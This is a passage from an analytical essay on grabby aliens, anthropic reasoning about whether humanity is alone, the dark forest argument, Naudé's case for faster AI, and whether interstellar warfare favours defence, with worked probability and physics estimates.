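Red dwarfs are the smallest and longest-lived stars. By one estimate, about 5 × 10^20 rocky planets orbit them in the observable universe, roughly fifty times as many as orbit stars more like the Sun. Whether these planets can support advanced life is unknown, but a 2017 review concluded that photosynthesis, and perhaps complex life, may be possible on them despite the stars' flares.

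In *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022), Tristan Cook rebuilt the grabby aliens model with eight uncertain inputs, including the number of hard steps, their difficulty and the longest time a planet can stay habitable. He used the same typicality reasoning as Hanson and colleagues but reached the opposite conclusion, with about 85 per cent confidence that no grabby civilization exists where Earth's descendants could meet it.

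The results differ because there are two ways to explain why humanity's time of appearance would be typical. Expanders may prevent late civilizations from arising, or late civilizations may be unable to arise anyway because the planets of long-lived stars are barren. Typicality reasoning favours both explanations, and the second does not require aliens. In one test, Cook initially gave a 0.3 per cent probability that no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years. Taking humanity's time of appearance into account raised that probability to 55 per cent and gave a 58 per cent probability that humanity is alone.

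If astronomers showed that planets of long-lived stars can support advanced life, the second explanation would fail and the case for expanders would be much stronger, though still not conclusive. When Cook assumed that some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years and gave all his inputs broad, even-handed ranges, he found a 59 per cent probability that we are alone. This fell to 40 per cent when he dropped the assumption that no grabby civilization is visible and assumed only that we are not inside one's territory.

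### Two ways to reason from our own existence

Treating humanity as a typical sample applies the self-sampling assumption, which is that you should reason as if you were randomly drawn from all the observers who actually exist in a chosen group, called the reference class. Its main competitor, the self-indication assumption, is that you should reason as if you were randomly drawn from all the observers who might have existed. Theories gain support under self-sampling if they imply that a large share of observers are in our position, and under self-indication if they imply that a large number are.

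Suppose there are two possible universes, equally likely before we consider our own existence. The sparse one produces two civilizations, one of which arises today in an untouched galaxy, as ours did. The crowded one produces 100, of which ten are like ours and 90 come later. Half of the civilizations in the sparse universe are in our position, compared with a tenth in the crowded one, so self-sampling favours the sparse universe by five to one. Self-indication favours the crowded universe by ten to one, because it has ten civilizations like ours and the sparse universe has one.

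Now suppose that expanders fill the crowded universe and prevent the 90 late civilizations from arising. All the remaining civilizations are like ours, so self-sampling favours the crowded universe by two to one. This is a simplified version of the grabby aliens argument.

| Who is in the reference class | Share like us, sparse universe | Share like us, crowded universe | Chance of crowded universe, self-sampling | Chance of crowded universe, self-indication |
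|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent civilizations, no deadline | 1 of 2 | 10 of 100 | 17% | 91% |
| Independent civilizations, with a deadline | 1 of 2 | 10 of 10 | 67% | 91% |
| The same, plus a million civilizations' worth of people in expanders' territory | 1 of 2 | 10 of 1,000,010 | 0.002% | 91% |

*The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox* (Barta, 2023) raises the objection in the last row. If it is surprising that we do not live around a red dwarf, it should surprise us even more that we do not live in a grabby civilization, since such civilizations would presumably contain most observers. The reasoning that rules out a universe full of red-dwarf civilizations would then rule out grabby civilizations too.

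Hanson and colleagues can reply that only civilizations that arose independently belong in the reference class. But Barta argues that if we can exclude the inhabitants of grabby civilizations because we know we are not among them, we can exclude the inhabitants of red-dwarf planets for the same reason, and then humans are no longer early. Another reply is that the expanders' territory might contain only machines, none of which count as observers. But the territory would be so large that even a very sparse population of observers could outnumber everyone else.

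The objection is weaker if civilizations in the sparse universe expand as well, because then most observers there are also unlike us. In Cook's model, every civilization has at least a 1 per cent chance of expanding, whichever universe it is in. Adding the expanders' inhabitants to the reference class raises his middle estimate of the chance that we are alone only from 85 to 89 per cent.

Cook's more damaging criticism is that Hanson and colleagues change the reference class partway through. They estimate the number of hard steps from the time Earth has left, which in effect compares humanity with civilizations on planets that last about as long. To show that humanity is early, they compare it with civilizations on all planets. If they kept to planets like Earth, humanity would not be especially early, because star formation is declining and nearly all life on such planets will appear within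 about 50 billion years. If they used all planets throughout, the evidence would favour either few hard steps or short-lived planets, and either would make humanity's earliness less puzzling.

### What self-indication predicts

Self-indication supports the existence of rivals without any appeal to earliness. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, derives the result in a few lines. Let X be the average number of expanding spheres that would have covered a given point by now, so that e^(−X) is the share of space still unclaimed. We have almost no idea how large X is, so Olson treats every order of magnitude as equally likely, which gives each value a starting weight proportional to 1/X. Self-indication multiplies this by the number of civilizations in our position. That number is proportional to X × e^(−X), because a universe with more expanders also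 produces more young civilizations but leaves them less room. The product is

(1/X) × X × e^(−X) = e^(−X).

X therefore has an average of 1 and a median of 0.69, and the share of the universe already claimed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100 per cent. The estimate of 40 to 50 per cent by Hanson and colleagues is near the middle of that range, but this derivation does not require assuming hard steps or habitable red dwarfs.

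Finnveden (2019), in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, estimates the same quantity by counting planets. Expanders moving at 80 per cent of light speed could have reached us by now from about 1.74 × 10^16 Earth-like planets. None did, so the chance that such a planet produces an expander is almost certainly below 10^−15. Under the self-indication assumption, the estimate is as high as this limit allows, with a median of 3.9 × 10^−17. Multiplying that by the number of planets gives 0.68, nearly identical to Olson's median. On average, Earth's descendants would find 95 per cent of the space they could reach already taken. Finnveden gets this result even when starting from the assumption that life probably begins on only about one planet in 10^100.

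Olson and Ord show that self-indication also favours slow expansion. It divides the prior probability of each possible expansion speed v by v³, because slower expanders leave more room for civilizations like ours. Someone who thought top speeds of 10 and 90 per cent of light speed equally likely should become 99.9 per cent sure of the slower one. They draw a testable prediction from this, that Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send small probes to other stars at a fifth of light speed, should run into unexpected difficulties.

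Self-indication also lowers the probability that a civilization like ours ever expands, and it makes each danger they all face on the way seem more likely to stop them. A search of the sky would not change this estimate, which would be reversed only if we started to expand ourselves.

Cook's calculations show how much depends on the choice of assumption. The table gives his probability that we are alone in the observable universe.

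| Starting view of how easily civilizations arise | Self-indication | Self-sampling, independent civilizations only | Self-sampling, including inhabitants of grabby civilizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | under 0.1% | 64% | 68% |
| Middle | under 0.1% | 85% | 89% |
| Pessimistic | under 0.1% | 92% | 95% |

Changing the starting view moves the self-sampling result by about 30 percentage points, while switching to self-indication makes it almost certain that we are not alone. The standard complaint against self-indication is that it produces such certainty from so little evidence. In a thought experiment called the Presumptuous Philosopher, someone who accepts self-indication keeps favoring the theory with more observers even as experimental evidence against that theory accumulates. Olson considers the use of self-indication the weakest part of his argument. But the results of self-sampling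 depend on a reference class that nobody knows how to choose.

### The case that we are alone

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that an empty sky is surprising only to people who are overconfident about how often life arises. Researchers usually estimate the number of civilizations by multiplying factors such as the number of planets, the share on which life begins and the share of those on which intelligence evolves. Using a single best guess for each factor can produce a large estimate even when there is a good chance that nobody else exists. Suppose there is a 50% chance that life begins on every suitable planet and a 50% chance that it begins on only one in 10^30. The expected share of suitable planets with life is then about half, but there is still an even chance that Earth is the only inhabited planet in the observable universe.

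Sandberg, Drexler and Ord therefore replace the single guesses with ranges. For the origin of life, they estimate r, the expected number of times life begins on a planet, so the chance that it begins at least once is 1 − e^(−r). They set the middle estimate of r at 1, which is generous, but allow a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. That range alone gives about a one-in-three chance that r is too small for us to expect life on even one of the rocky planets in the observable universe. According to Cook, a version of the calculation based on published estimates gives a 38 per cent chance that fewer than one civilization exists in the observable universe today. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord consider those estimates optimistic and think more defensible ones would give a higher chance of little or no alien life. The lack of any visible sign of aliens raises that chance further.

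This method draws no conclusion from the fact that we exist, because some civilization would find itself here however rare life was. Anyone who accepts the self-indication assumption will object that the method omits the most important evidence. But it doesn't depend on a reference class or a view about red dwarfs. Its main claim is also hard to dispute, since nobody knows the probability of life beginning to within dozens of orders of magnitude.

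In a 2023 comment reproduced in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025), Ord wrote that he thinks we are more likely to be alone in the region we can affect, but called the alternative "quite a plausible possibility". That region is only about 5 per cent of the observable universe, so it could easily be empty even if the observable universe is not. Even then, rivals from outside could reach its edges. If an average of ten civilizations per observable universe start expanding today at nearly light speed, there is a 64 per cent chance that none starts within the region we can affect. There is also a 97 per cent chance that at least one starts close enough for its territory to meet ours.

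### Expansion that leaves no mark

Hanson and colleagues accept that an expanding civilization might let others arise inside its territory, but they leave such cases out of their model because the newcomers should be able to see that they are inside it. The philosopher Magnus Vinding has proposed an exception, in which older civilizations have already expanded without visibly changing the sky and suppress only emerging rivals. These civilizations need not be hiding out of fear, as in the dark forest argument. In that case, Earth's descendants would notice nothing until they tried to expand.

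This idea has the advantage of not requiring every civilization to make the same choice independently. If the first expander adopted the policy, it could impose that policy on everyone who came later. But the policy would have to hold for billions of years among settlements that could never communicate with one another. Kipping cites Forgan, who finds such uniformity contrived even within one galaxy. He also cites Forgan's finding that probes built to hunt other probes would not greatly reduce their numbers. This suggests that suppression would have to begin before a rival's probes had spread.

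Quiet expansion would also change what we can infer from our existence. Olson and Finnveden can set an upper limit on the number of expanders only because they assume that expanders would have prevented us from arising. Expanders that leave young civilizations alone could be far more common. But they would not explain why humans are early, because if they intervene only when someone begins to expand, civilizations can keep arising around red dwarfs for trillions of years. The earliness argument therefore does not support Vinding's proposal. Self-indication does, because a universe with quiet expanders has room for many more civilizations like ours, but people distrust self-indication because it leads to sweeping conclusions like this one.

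### What searches have found and what could settle the matter

A civilization that used most of a galaxy's starlight would release that energy as heat, which infrared telescopes could detect. In 2015, Griffith and colleagues published a survey of about 100,000 galaxies and found none in which a civilization was using more than 85 per cent of the starlight. The survey covered only as many galaxies as Hanson and colleagues expect in one of the smallest grabby territories, and it would have missed a civilization that used half of the starlight. As of June 2026, no detection had been confirmed, and Kipping still treated the absence of expanders from our own galaxy as a fact that needed explaining.

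A deeper survey would be informative even if it found nothing. Suppose self-indication has made someone 99.9 per cent sure that expanders are slow. By Olson and Ord's formula, a survey able to detect half of all visible expanders would cut that confidence to 63 per cent if it found none, and a perfect survey that found none would return it to 50 per cent. Olson calculates that even after a perfect survey with no detections, self-indication still implies that expanders will eventually fill about 95 per cent of the universe if they move at half the speed of light, and about 14 per cent if they move at a tenth of it.

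Studies of nearby planets would test the other premises. If the origin of life is a hard step, signs of life should be rare in the atmospheres of Earth-like planets. If only oxygen-producing photosynthesis is hard, astronomers should find many planets with simple life but few with oxygen-rich air. Many old planets with oxygen-rich air would support Mills and colleagues. Evidence that red-dwarf planets can support complex life would greatly strengthen the case for expanders under self-sampling, but would hardly change it under self-indication, which already implies that expanders exist.

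Waiting for light from an expanding civilization to reach Earth will not help settle whether rivals exist. In the simulated universe that best fits the evidence in Cook's model, the chance that such light first arrives in the next century is about one in 20 million. Quiet expanders would be the hardest rivals to rule out, because Vinding's proposal predicts a sky that looks empty.

### What a planner could reasonably believe

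Neither anthropic assumption is generally accepted, so a planner has reason to give both some weight. Each entry in the table is the probability that expanding rivals exist. It combines Cook's self-sampling results for independent civilizations with an assumed probability of 1 under self-indication.

| Weight on self-indication | Civilizations arise rarely | Middle view | Civilizations arise easily |
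|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8% | 15% | 36% |
| 10% | 17% | 24% | 42% |
| 50% | 54% | 58% | 68% |
| 90% | 91% | 92% | 94% |

Some people prefer not to adjust the probabilities and instead ask which possible universes should count most in a decision. If civilizations like ours are common, many planners elsewhere are in effect making the same choice, so more depends on it. Finnveden shows that someone who wants the greatest total amount of good should then act as if they accepted the self-indication assumption. Cook finds that someone who cares about average well-being should usually act as if we are alone, unless they expect large gains from trade with other civilizations.

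The high figures depend on expansion being possible and not extraordinarily rare. Cook assumes that at least one in 100 civilizations like ours goes on to expand, and Finnveden assumes at least one in 10,000. Without a minimum like these, self-indication could instead favour a universe with many civilizations that never expand. A planner deciding how to govern expansion can accept this condition, because there is nothing to govern if expansion is impossible. If expansion is possible, a reasonable probability that expanding rivals exist could be anywhere from about 10 to 95 per cent. A much lower probability would require near-certainty that self-indication is wrong, and a much higher one would require near-certainty that it is right.

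## The dark forest argument and what it would require

Expanding rivals, if they exist, might threaten the survival of a singleton from Earth as well as limit the size of its domain. The dark forest argument, named after a 2008 novel by Liu Cixin, concludes that civilizations unable to trust one another should hide and should destroy any others they detect. The case for hiding rests on fairly weak assumptions, but the case for striking needs much stronger ones, some of which are hard to combine.

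### From the novel to the premises

In the novel, the astrophysicist Ye Wenjie gives the sociologist Luo Ji two axioms and two concepts from which to work out how civilizations must behave. *The Dark Forest*, a Fiction Unbound essay on the book, quotes the axioms. Together with the concepts, once those are spelled out, the axioms make four premises.

1. Survival is the primary need of every civilization.
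2. Civilizations keep growing, but the amount of matter in the universe is fixed, so they eventually compete for it.
3. Civilizations light years apart cannot verify each other's intentions. Each may attack out of fear that the other will, and each knows this about the other. Liu calls this a chain of suspicion.
4. A weak civilization can become a strong one before news of the change reaches its neighbours. Liu calls this a technological explosion.

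Luo Ji concludes that the universe is like a dark forest full of armed hunters, who move silently and shoot anyone they find.

*Where to Search For Life* (2026) lists earlier novelists who had similar ideas: Leinster in 1945, Renmore in 1976 and Bear in 1987. Scientists reached a related idea while debating why we see no aliens. When Frank Tipler argued in 1981 that there are none, Carl Sagan and William Newman replied that intelligent species would restrain their own growth and try to destroy any species that did not, according to *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2018).

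Liu's version is more extreme than most. Smith (2024), in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, points out that earlier writers such as David Brin imagined civilizations hiding from one or more killers, while Liu makes killing the rational policy for everyone. A single killer is enough to justify hiding, but striking is justified only if it leaves the attacker safer than before.

### When a strike pays

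The axioms of survival and scarcity do not lead to Luo Ji's conclusion by themselves. *Dark Forest Theory* (Ou, 2026) rebuilds the argument as a game whose mathematics does not include finite resources. According to the paper, civilizations that accept both axioms could still live in peace if they could verify each other's intentions, if someone enforced treaties, if strikes nearly always failed, or if messages travelled fast enough for each side to punish the other's misconduct.

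We can write the decision to strike as an inequality. Let L be the value a civilization puts on its own survival, and w the chance that the other civilization will destroy it if left alone. Striking is better if

w × L > K + f × L + x × L,

where K is the cost of the strike, f is the chance that it fails and the target destroys the attacker in return, and x is the chance that a third party notices the attack and destroys the attacker. Adding f and x is accurate enough while both are small. The table gives some invented cases, with everything as a percentage of L.

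| Case | Danger of waiting (w) | Cost of the strike (K) | Failure and retaliation (f) | Exposure (x) | Total for striking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equals, few witnesses | 27 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 12 | Strike |
| Equals, many witnesses | 27 | 1 | 9 | 20 | 30 | Wait |
| Equals, both dispersed | 15 | 1 | 25 | 2 | 28 | Wait |
| Weak target that cannot retaliate | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | Strike |

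In the first two cases, each side's strikes succeed nine times in ten, and each side thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other will attack. Waiting therefore carries a 27 per cent risk of destruction. Striking carries a 9 per cent risk, because one strike in ten fails and the survivors' reply then succeeds nine times in ten. When both sides disperse, strikes succeed only half the time, which makes waiting safer and striking more dangerous.

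Valuing survival above everything does not in itself favour striking, because survival is at risk on both sides of the inequality. A larger L only makes K matter less. For two equal civilizations with no witnesses, whose strikes succeed with probability q, Ou shows that striking is better only if the chance r that the other will attack satisfies

r > 1 − q + K / (q × L).

If strikes succeed 70 per cent of the time, a civilization should strike only if it thinks its chance of being attacked is above about 30 per cent, however much it values survival.

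In the novel, the chain of suspicion pushes that chance towards certainty. Suppose 10 per cent of civilizations are hostile and attack whatever they find. Some peaceful civilizations might attack out of fear of these, which raises the danger and frightens others into attacking too. But the chain can start only if some peaceful civilizations would attack even with very little fear. If they are all alike and strikes succeed 70 per cent of the time, a 10 per cent danger is below the threshold at which they would attack, so the chain stops immediately. If strikes succeed 95 per cent of the time, the threshold is about 5 per cent and everyone attacks.

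Peace is still fragile in the 70 per cent case. It lasts if both sides expect it to, but a civilization that can't predict what peaceful neighbours will do, and so gives even odds that they will attack, is safer striking if a strike has more than about a 45 per cent chance of success.

The last case in the table is the closest to Earth's. Ou simulated a universe in which civilizations grow, learn from what they see and apply these rules. Peaceful civilizations attacked 68 per cent of those they found that were at least five times weaker, but only 1 per cent of their equals. They almost stopped attacking when the loss to the attacker from each strike rose from 0.05 to 5 per cent of the value of survival. In a different simulation, where successful civilizations passed on their habits, striking died out under the standard settings because most victims had never noticed their attacker. These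 simulations are not evidence about real aliens, but they suggest that the danger comes less from mutual fear than from strong civilizations that can kill weak ones at little loss to themselves.

### Unseen witnesses and unreadable messages

An attacker also has to consider civilizations it has not found. Korhonen (2013) and Yu (2015) both made this point informally, but most of the formal models leave it out. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) examines sixteen treatments, ten of which assume that everyone involved is known. *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026) turns Liu's plots into games of survival, deterrence and first contact, one of which includes anonymous outsiders.

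Dam gives the attacker a strong reason to strike first by assuming that its neighbour is certain to attack in every later period, with a 99 per cent chance of success each time. If nobody else intervenes, a civilization that strikes first can expect to be alive at the start of 2.63 of the next three periods, compared with 1.91 if it does nothing. But striking is the better choice, whatever else the civilization believes, only if it puts the chance of outside intervention at 44.5 per cent or less. Above that, some beliefs about what the outsiders would do make waiting better. With 200 later periods instead of three, the limit falls to 3.9 per cent.

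Dam's result undermines any confident advice based only on the neighbour in view, including advice to hold back. Outsiders might punish an attacker, but they might also help it. Dam describes a case in which a strike accidentally saves the attacker because it draws in a weak enemy, and a stronger one then goes after someone else.

In *A Game of Stars*, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) think the two sides could not simply talk, because people learn an unknown language by interacting with its speakers in a shared setting, which radio signals don't provide. Without real communication, fear could drive both sides to attack. *Broadcasting in the Dark Forest* (2016) adds that the limit set by the speed of light is an important unstated premise, since easy communication and travel might make cooperation possible.

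Sacrifices might build trust where messages fail. In Ou's model, a civilization can prove that it is peaceful by making a sacrifice that no hostile civilization would find worthwhile, such as disarming irreversibly. Nobody knows whether a civilization could prove its disarmament across light years. Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, offer a different reason for trust. Finding one civilization nearby would suggest that there are many others we have not found, and that something may be keeping them all from attacking. If both sides reasoned this way, neither would need to attack out of fear.

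### Whether silence could hide Earth

Radio silence would hide human technology but not the presence of life on Earth. Earth's atmosphere has contained oxygen for roughly two billion years, which a distant astronomer could read as a sign of life. Human broadcasts have travelled only about 100 light years, and according to a comment on the LessWrong post *Dark Forest Theories*, they soon fade into background noise.

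Smith's main scientific objection is that space is transparent. A civilization with large telescopes could inspect every star and destroy whatever it found, without waiting for anyone to send a message. Rob Wiblin of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours makes a similar point in a talk based on an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. He says Earth's orbit is predictable billions of years ahead, so a civilization that controlled a whole neighbouring galaxy could probably hit Earth from there.

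Wiblin takes Earth's billion years without an alien strike as good evidence that no civilization near our galaxy that could strike us wants to eliminate competitors. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody would survive to observe a strike that sterilized their planet. Under the self-indication assumption, Earth's record is still evidence against civilizations that eliminate competitors, since a universe full of them would contain fewer civilizations like ours. Under the self-sampling assumption, it is much weaker evidence.

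Defenders of the argument can also reply that hunters ignore microbes and forests and attack only when they detect technology. In that case, Earth's survival so far is very weak evidence against the argument. Even with weapons that travel at light speed, only a civilization within about 50 light years could have detected the first broadcasts and hit Earth by now.

Waiting for signs of technology makes a hunter's strike less reliable. A hunter 1,000 light years away that waits for radio signals cannot hit Earth until at least 2,000 years after the first broadcast. Wiblin thinks humans could almost certainly have backup settlements in random orbits around the solar system within 1,000 years. If so, the hunter would have to be within roughly 500 light years to catch everyone on one planet. Liu's technological explosion is a reason to strike before any technology is visible, but Earth would then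 have been an obvious target for a very long time.

Hunters could avoid this dilemma by stationing armed probes near every star. The probes could leave life alone, even life that used radio, and destroy only civilizations that began to spread, much as Vinding's quiet expanders would. This is the most defensible version of the argument, but it no longer describes civilizations of similar power hiding in fear of one another. One older civilization, or a few, would already control the region, and we could not hide from them because their probes would already be here.

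Smith also asks who does the killing if everyone is hiding and nobody dares to build anything large. A few hunters might be enough, if they could attack without revealing themselves. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes ships so fast that their light reaches a target only 0.15 seconds before they do, and suggests that this threat would give civilizations a motive to hide or to strike first. But according to National Geographic's *What if aliens exist—but they're just hiding from us?*, experts consider the dark forest one of the less likely explanations for why we haven't found aliens.

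### Hunters and expanders

Grabby civilizations are visible by assumption, so in a dark forest, hunters should destroy them first. If grabby civilizations fill millions of galaxies anyway, the hunters must have failed to stop them.

Distance makes such a failure easy to understand. Suppose a civilization starts expanding at 90 per cent of light speed, and the nearest hunter is 100 million light years away. When the hunter first sees the expansion, the frontier is only 10 million light years away and will arrive in about 11 million years. A light-speed strike on the expander's home planet would land some 89 million years after that, far too late to stop the expansion.

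Both accounts could be true if hunting happens within galaxies and expansion happens between them. Hunters would kill young civilizations on single planets, and the very few that escaped would grow too large to kill. But hunting within a galaxy requires several civilizations to be there at once. The estimates of Hanson and colleagues make that unlikely unless almost no quiet civilization ever becomes grabby. Hunters might be the reason so few do, but they would have to be extraordinarily thorough, and for that they would probably need to spread through the galaxy themselves.

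The two accounts could also describe different stages of one civilization. It would hide while a single attack could destroy it, then expand openly once it had dispersed. The main question would then be how long the vulnerable stage lasts.

### Hiding, dispersing and keeping everyone quiet

Fear of discovery and fear of attack lead to opposite policies. A civilization that fears discovery should avoid building huge structures around its star or launching waves of probes, but one that fears attack should leave its home planet as soon as it can.

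In Ou's model, hiding is better than broadcasting if

(increase in the chance of detection) × (extra risk of destruction once detected) × L > benefits of contact + cost of hiding.

Deliberate messages to the stars can easily fail this test, because their benefits are speculative and the risk is real if even a few civilizations are hostile. Expansion passes much more easily. Suppose hunters have a 90 per cent chance of noticing Earth's atmosphere anyway, expansion makes detection certain, and detection adds a 10 per cent risk of destruction. Trying to stay hidden then saves 1 per cent of L, but Earth's descendants give up almost everything they could have built elsewhere. Only a civilization that took Liu's first axiom literally, and would give up any amount of growth for any gain in safety, should accept that trade. The calculation also leaves out the protection that dispersal gives.

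The conflict between spreading out and staying hidden is mildest close to home. Small settlements on irregular orbits would survive an attack on Earth and would probably be hard to see from a distance. The conflict becomes serious when settlers want to use a large share of the Sun's output, because the waste heat would reveal them.

Silence also fails if one group breaks it. Holle, in *Game Theory in Space*, proposes making concealment a founding principle of space law, but a law that almost everyone obeyed would not be enough. If 1,000 groups owned powerful transmitters, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of sending a message in any given year, someone would almost certainly send one within a century. With only ten such groups, the chance would be about 10 per cent. Nobody can call a signal back, and the senders may believe that contact would benefit everyone. Discovering an alien civilization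 would make enforcement harder still. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis warn that its location would be dangerous information, because anyone who knew it could make contact fairly easily.

A singleton could solve this problem on Earth by controlling every powerful transmitter. People who believe in the dark forest therefore have a reason to want a singleton. Its control would weaken as settlers spread, since every colony could transmit and the most distant ones could no longer exchange messages with home. To guarantee lasting silence, it would have to forbid distant settlement or send only settlers whose values would keep them quiet for billions of years.

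### Naudé's case for faster AI

In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Naudé (2023) draws a different lesson from the dark forest and argues, through a thought experiment, that humanity should develop AI faster. He expects AI on Earth to surpass human intelligence, become a singleton and perhaps eventually colonize the galaxy. If Earth is not special, the same has probably happened elsewhere, so any advanced civilization we meet is likely to be an AI.

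Naudé argues that an alien civilization might destroy us as a precaution, as in the dark forest, or might want the solar system because of what he calls a galactic colonization imperative. Natural selection favours civilizations that expand, and even a peaceful one may need to claim its neighbourhood before a hostile one does. Humans may need advanced AI to detect and resist such a civilization, so he argues that holding AI back could eventually lead to our extinction. He also recommends sustained economic growth, more research into why we see no aliens and, perhaps, radio silence.

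The game behind the first reason leaves out everything that might deter an attack. An alien civilization that hears from Earth can reply, stay silent or strike. Striking removes a possible future threat with no downside, while the other choices gain it nothing, so it always strikes. This amounts to setting the cost of the strike, the risk of retaliation and the risk of exposure to zero in the inequality above. Naudé acknowledges that humans may be projecting their evolved fears onto machines, which might prefer to cooperate or to avoid one another.

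The argument for speed has a larger gap. Naudé reasons that humanity would have at least a small chance of surviving an alien AI if it had advanced AI of its own, and might face extinction without it. That is a reason to develop advanced AI eventually, but developing it sooner helps only if the aliens arrive during the time saved. He cites Hanson's estimate that we will meet a grabby civilization in about 500 million years, so developing AI a century sooner would make almost no difference.

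A sudden strike could come sooner. If Earth's billion years without one suggest an annual chance of about one in a billion, getting AI a century earlier would remove at most a one-in-ten-million risk. If rushing raised the chance of an AI catastrophe by even one in a million, it would do ten times as much harm as good. Earth's record could understate the danger, both because nobody survives to report a strike and because radio has made humans easier to notice. But the danger would have to be enormously greater than the record suggests to justify much extra risk from AI, and Naudé himself says the problem of aligning AI with human interests is unsolved.

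Rapid AI development also fits poorly with Naudé's advice to keep quiet. He quotes Baum and colleagues' warning that humanity should avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilization, because that might provoke an attack. In Ou's simulation of growing civilizations, allowing sudden jumps in capability doubled the share of discovered civilizations that peaceful ones attacked, from 18 to 36 per cent. Naudé's argument works better against a permanent ban on advanced AI, since a civilization that never developed it might one day face expanding civilizations that had.

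## War, deterrence and agreement between civilizations

Whether another expanding civilization would threaten a singleton or only limit how far it can expand depends on how hard it is to seize galaxies that are already held. Defence is dominant when holding resources takes much less effort than seizing them from a prepared holder. There are good physical reasons to expect defence to be dominant between galaxies, but this would not protect a civilization that still lives on one planet.

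Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, imagines a war between the Milky Way and its neighbour Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. A different civilization fills each galaxy, controls the energy of all its stars and has no useful technology left to invent. Neither can break the known laws of physics. The galaxies are very close by cosmic standards, which helps the attacker. Millidge considers three weapons: lasers, projectiles that travel at nearly the speed of light, and ships carrying invaders. Wiblin retold the analysis in 2026 and kept most of its numbers, some of which are wrong.

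### Lasers against moving targets

The attacker powers lasers with Dyson spheres, swarms of collectors that surround its stars and capture their light. Intergalactic space is so empty that the beams lose almost no energy on the way. The target gets no warning, because no signal can travel faster than the beams. Millidge supposes that the attacker could concentrate 10^35 watts, the output of about 260 million Suns, on a spot a few hundred kilometres in radius.

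He calculates that this beam would vaporize Earth in 10 microseconds, and Wiblin estimates a few microseconds. But pulling Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 2 × 10^32 joules, which the beam would need about two milliseconds to deliver.

The size of the mirrors is a more serious problem. Light spreads as it travels, so a beam of wavelength λ from a mirror of width D makes a spot at distance L with a radius of about

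r = 1.22 × λ × L / D.

Millidge suggests mirrors thousands of kilometres across. At a wavelength of one micron, a 5,000-kilometre mirror in Andromeda would light up a spot about 6 million kilometres in radius. Narrowing that radius to 300 kilometres would take a mirror, or an array of smaller ones acting together, nearly 100 million kilometres wide, about 0.6 of the distance from Earth to the Sun. An anonymous physics critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, points out that Millidge's mirrors are too small but overcorrects. Its mirrors of 10^14 to 10^15 metres would focus the beam to within a few hundred metres or less.

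A laser of the right size would be hard to build but perhaps not impossible. A Dyson sphere as wide as Earth's orbit is three times wider than the array, though the builders would have to keep the parts aligned to a fraction of a micron. An attacker would also need much less to destroy a planet, since even the 6-million-kilometre spot would deliver enough energy to Earth to destroy it in about half an hour.

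Another objection in the critique is that lasers spread across a galaxy could not coordinate during a battle, because their signals travel no faster than light. This delay would stop them from acting as one giant mirror, but each star's laser could focus its own beam and fire on a timetable fixed thousands of years earlier.

The defender's main protection is the age of the attacker's information. Observers in Andromeda see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and their beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker can predict the positions of stars and planets over that time, but not the position of a habitat that has changed course. The table shows how far a habitat could stray, ignoring gravity, if it changed speed once, just after the light the attacker sees had left.

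| Change of speed | Radius of the area where the habitat could be | Strength of the beam if it covers the whole area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre per second | 0.017 light years | 940 times sunlight on Earth |
| 10 metres per second | 0.17 light years | 9 times sunlight |
| 100 metres per second | 1.7 light years | a tenth of sunlight |

A change of 1 metre per second would not be enough, since the widened beam could still heat the habitat to about 1,500 kelvin. A change of 100 metres per second would make the widened beam harmless. The attacker could search with a narrow beam instead, but at a thousand spots a second, one pass over the area would take about 90 billion years.

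Millidge therefore advises a cautious civilization to take the hydrogen out of its stars and share it among billions of habitats on irregular, changing orbits. Anything it leaves around a star should be expendable. Spreading out this way wastes some energy and slows thought, since large minds are fastest when their parts are close together. Scattered habitats also give off as much waste heat as concentrated ones, an objection raised in the critique. But the defence can work even if the habitats are visible, as long as they have moved out of the beam's path by the time it arrives.

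Another of his suggestions, sheltering important equipment behind a black hole, does fail, because the hole's gravity bends passing light inwards and concentrates some of it in the area behind the hole.

### Projectiles and invaders

A projectile can hit a moving habitat because it can look for targets and steer as it approaches. But it travels more slowly than light, so the defender may see it coming. If it covers a distance L at a fraction v of light speed, the longest possible warning is

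(L / c) × (1/v − 1).

A projectile launched from Andromeda at 90 per cent of light speed would allow about 280,000 years of warning, slightly more than the 250,000 that Millidge and Wiblin give. A faster projectile shortens the warning but takes more energy to launch.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Warning if spotted at launch | Warning if spotted 1,000 light years away | Energy per kilogram, compared with the slowest |
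|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 280,000 years | 110 years | 1 |
| 99% | 25,000 years | 10 years | 4.7 |
| 99.9% | 2,500 years | 1 year | 16.5 |

Instead of destroying the projectile, the defender can use a laser to blind its sensors and boil material off one side, which pushes it off course. Millidge thinks this would take far fewer resources than the launch. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* disputes how few it would take, using the example of a billion-kilogram projectile at 90 per cent of light speed, one light hour from its target. To make it miss by 100 kilometres, the defender must push it sideways at 25 metres per second, which by the paper's estimate takes about 10^20 joules.

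That estimate is too low for a defender stationed at the target. By the time the defender has seen the projectile and the laser beam has reached it, only about 210 seconds of flight remain, not the 4,000 assumed in the critique, so the push must be about twenty times stronger. Even so, the launch took about 10^26 joules, more than 50,000 times the energy the defender needs. If the defender spots the projectile a light year away, a sideways push of only about 5 centimetres per second is enough, provided the projectile can no longer steer back.

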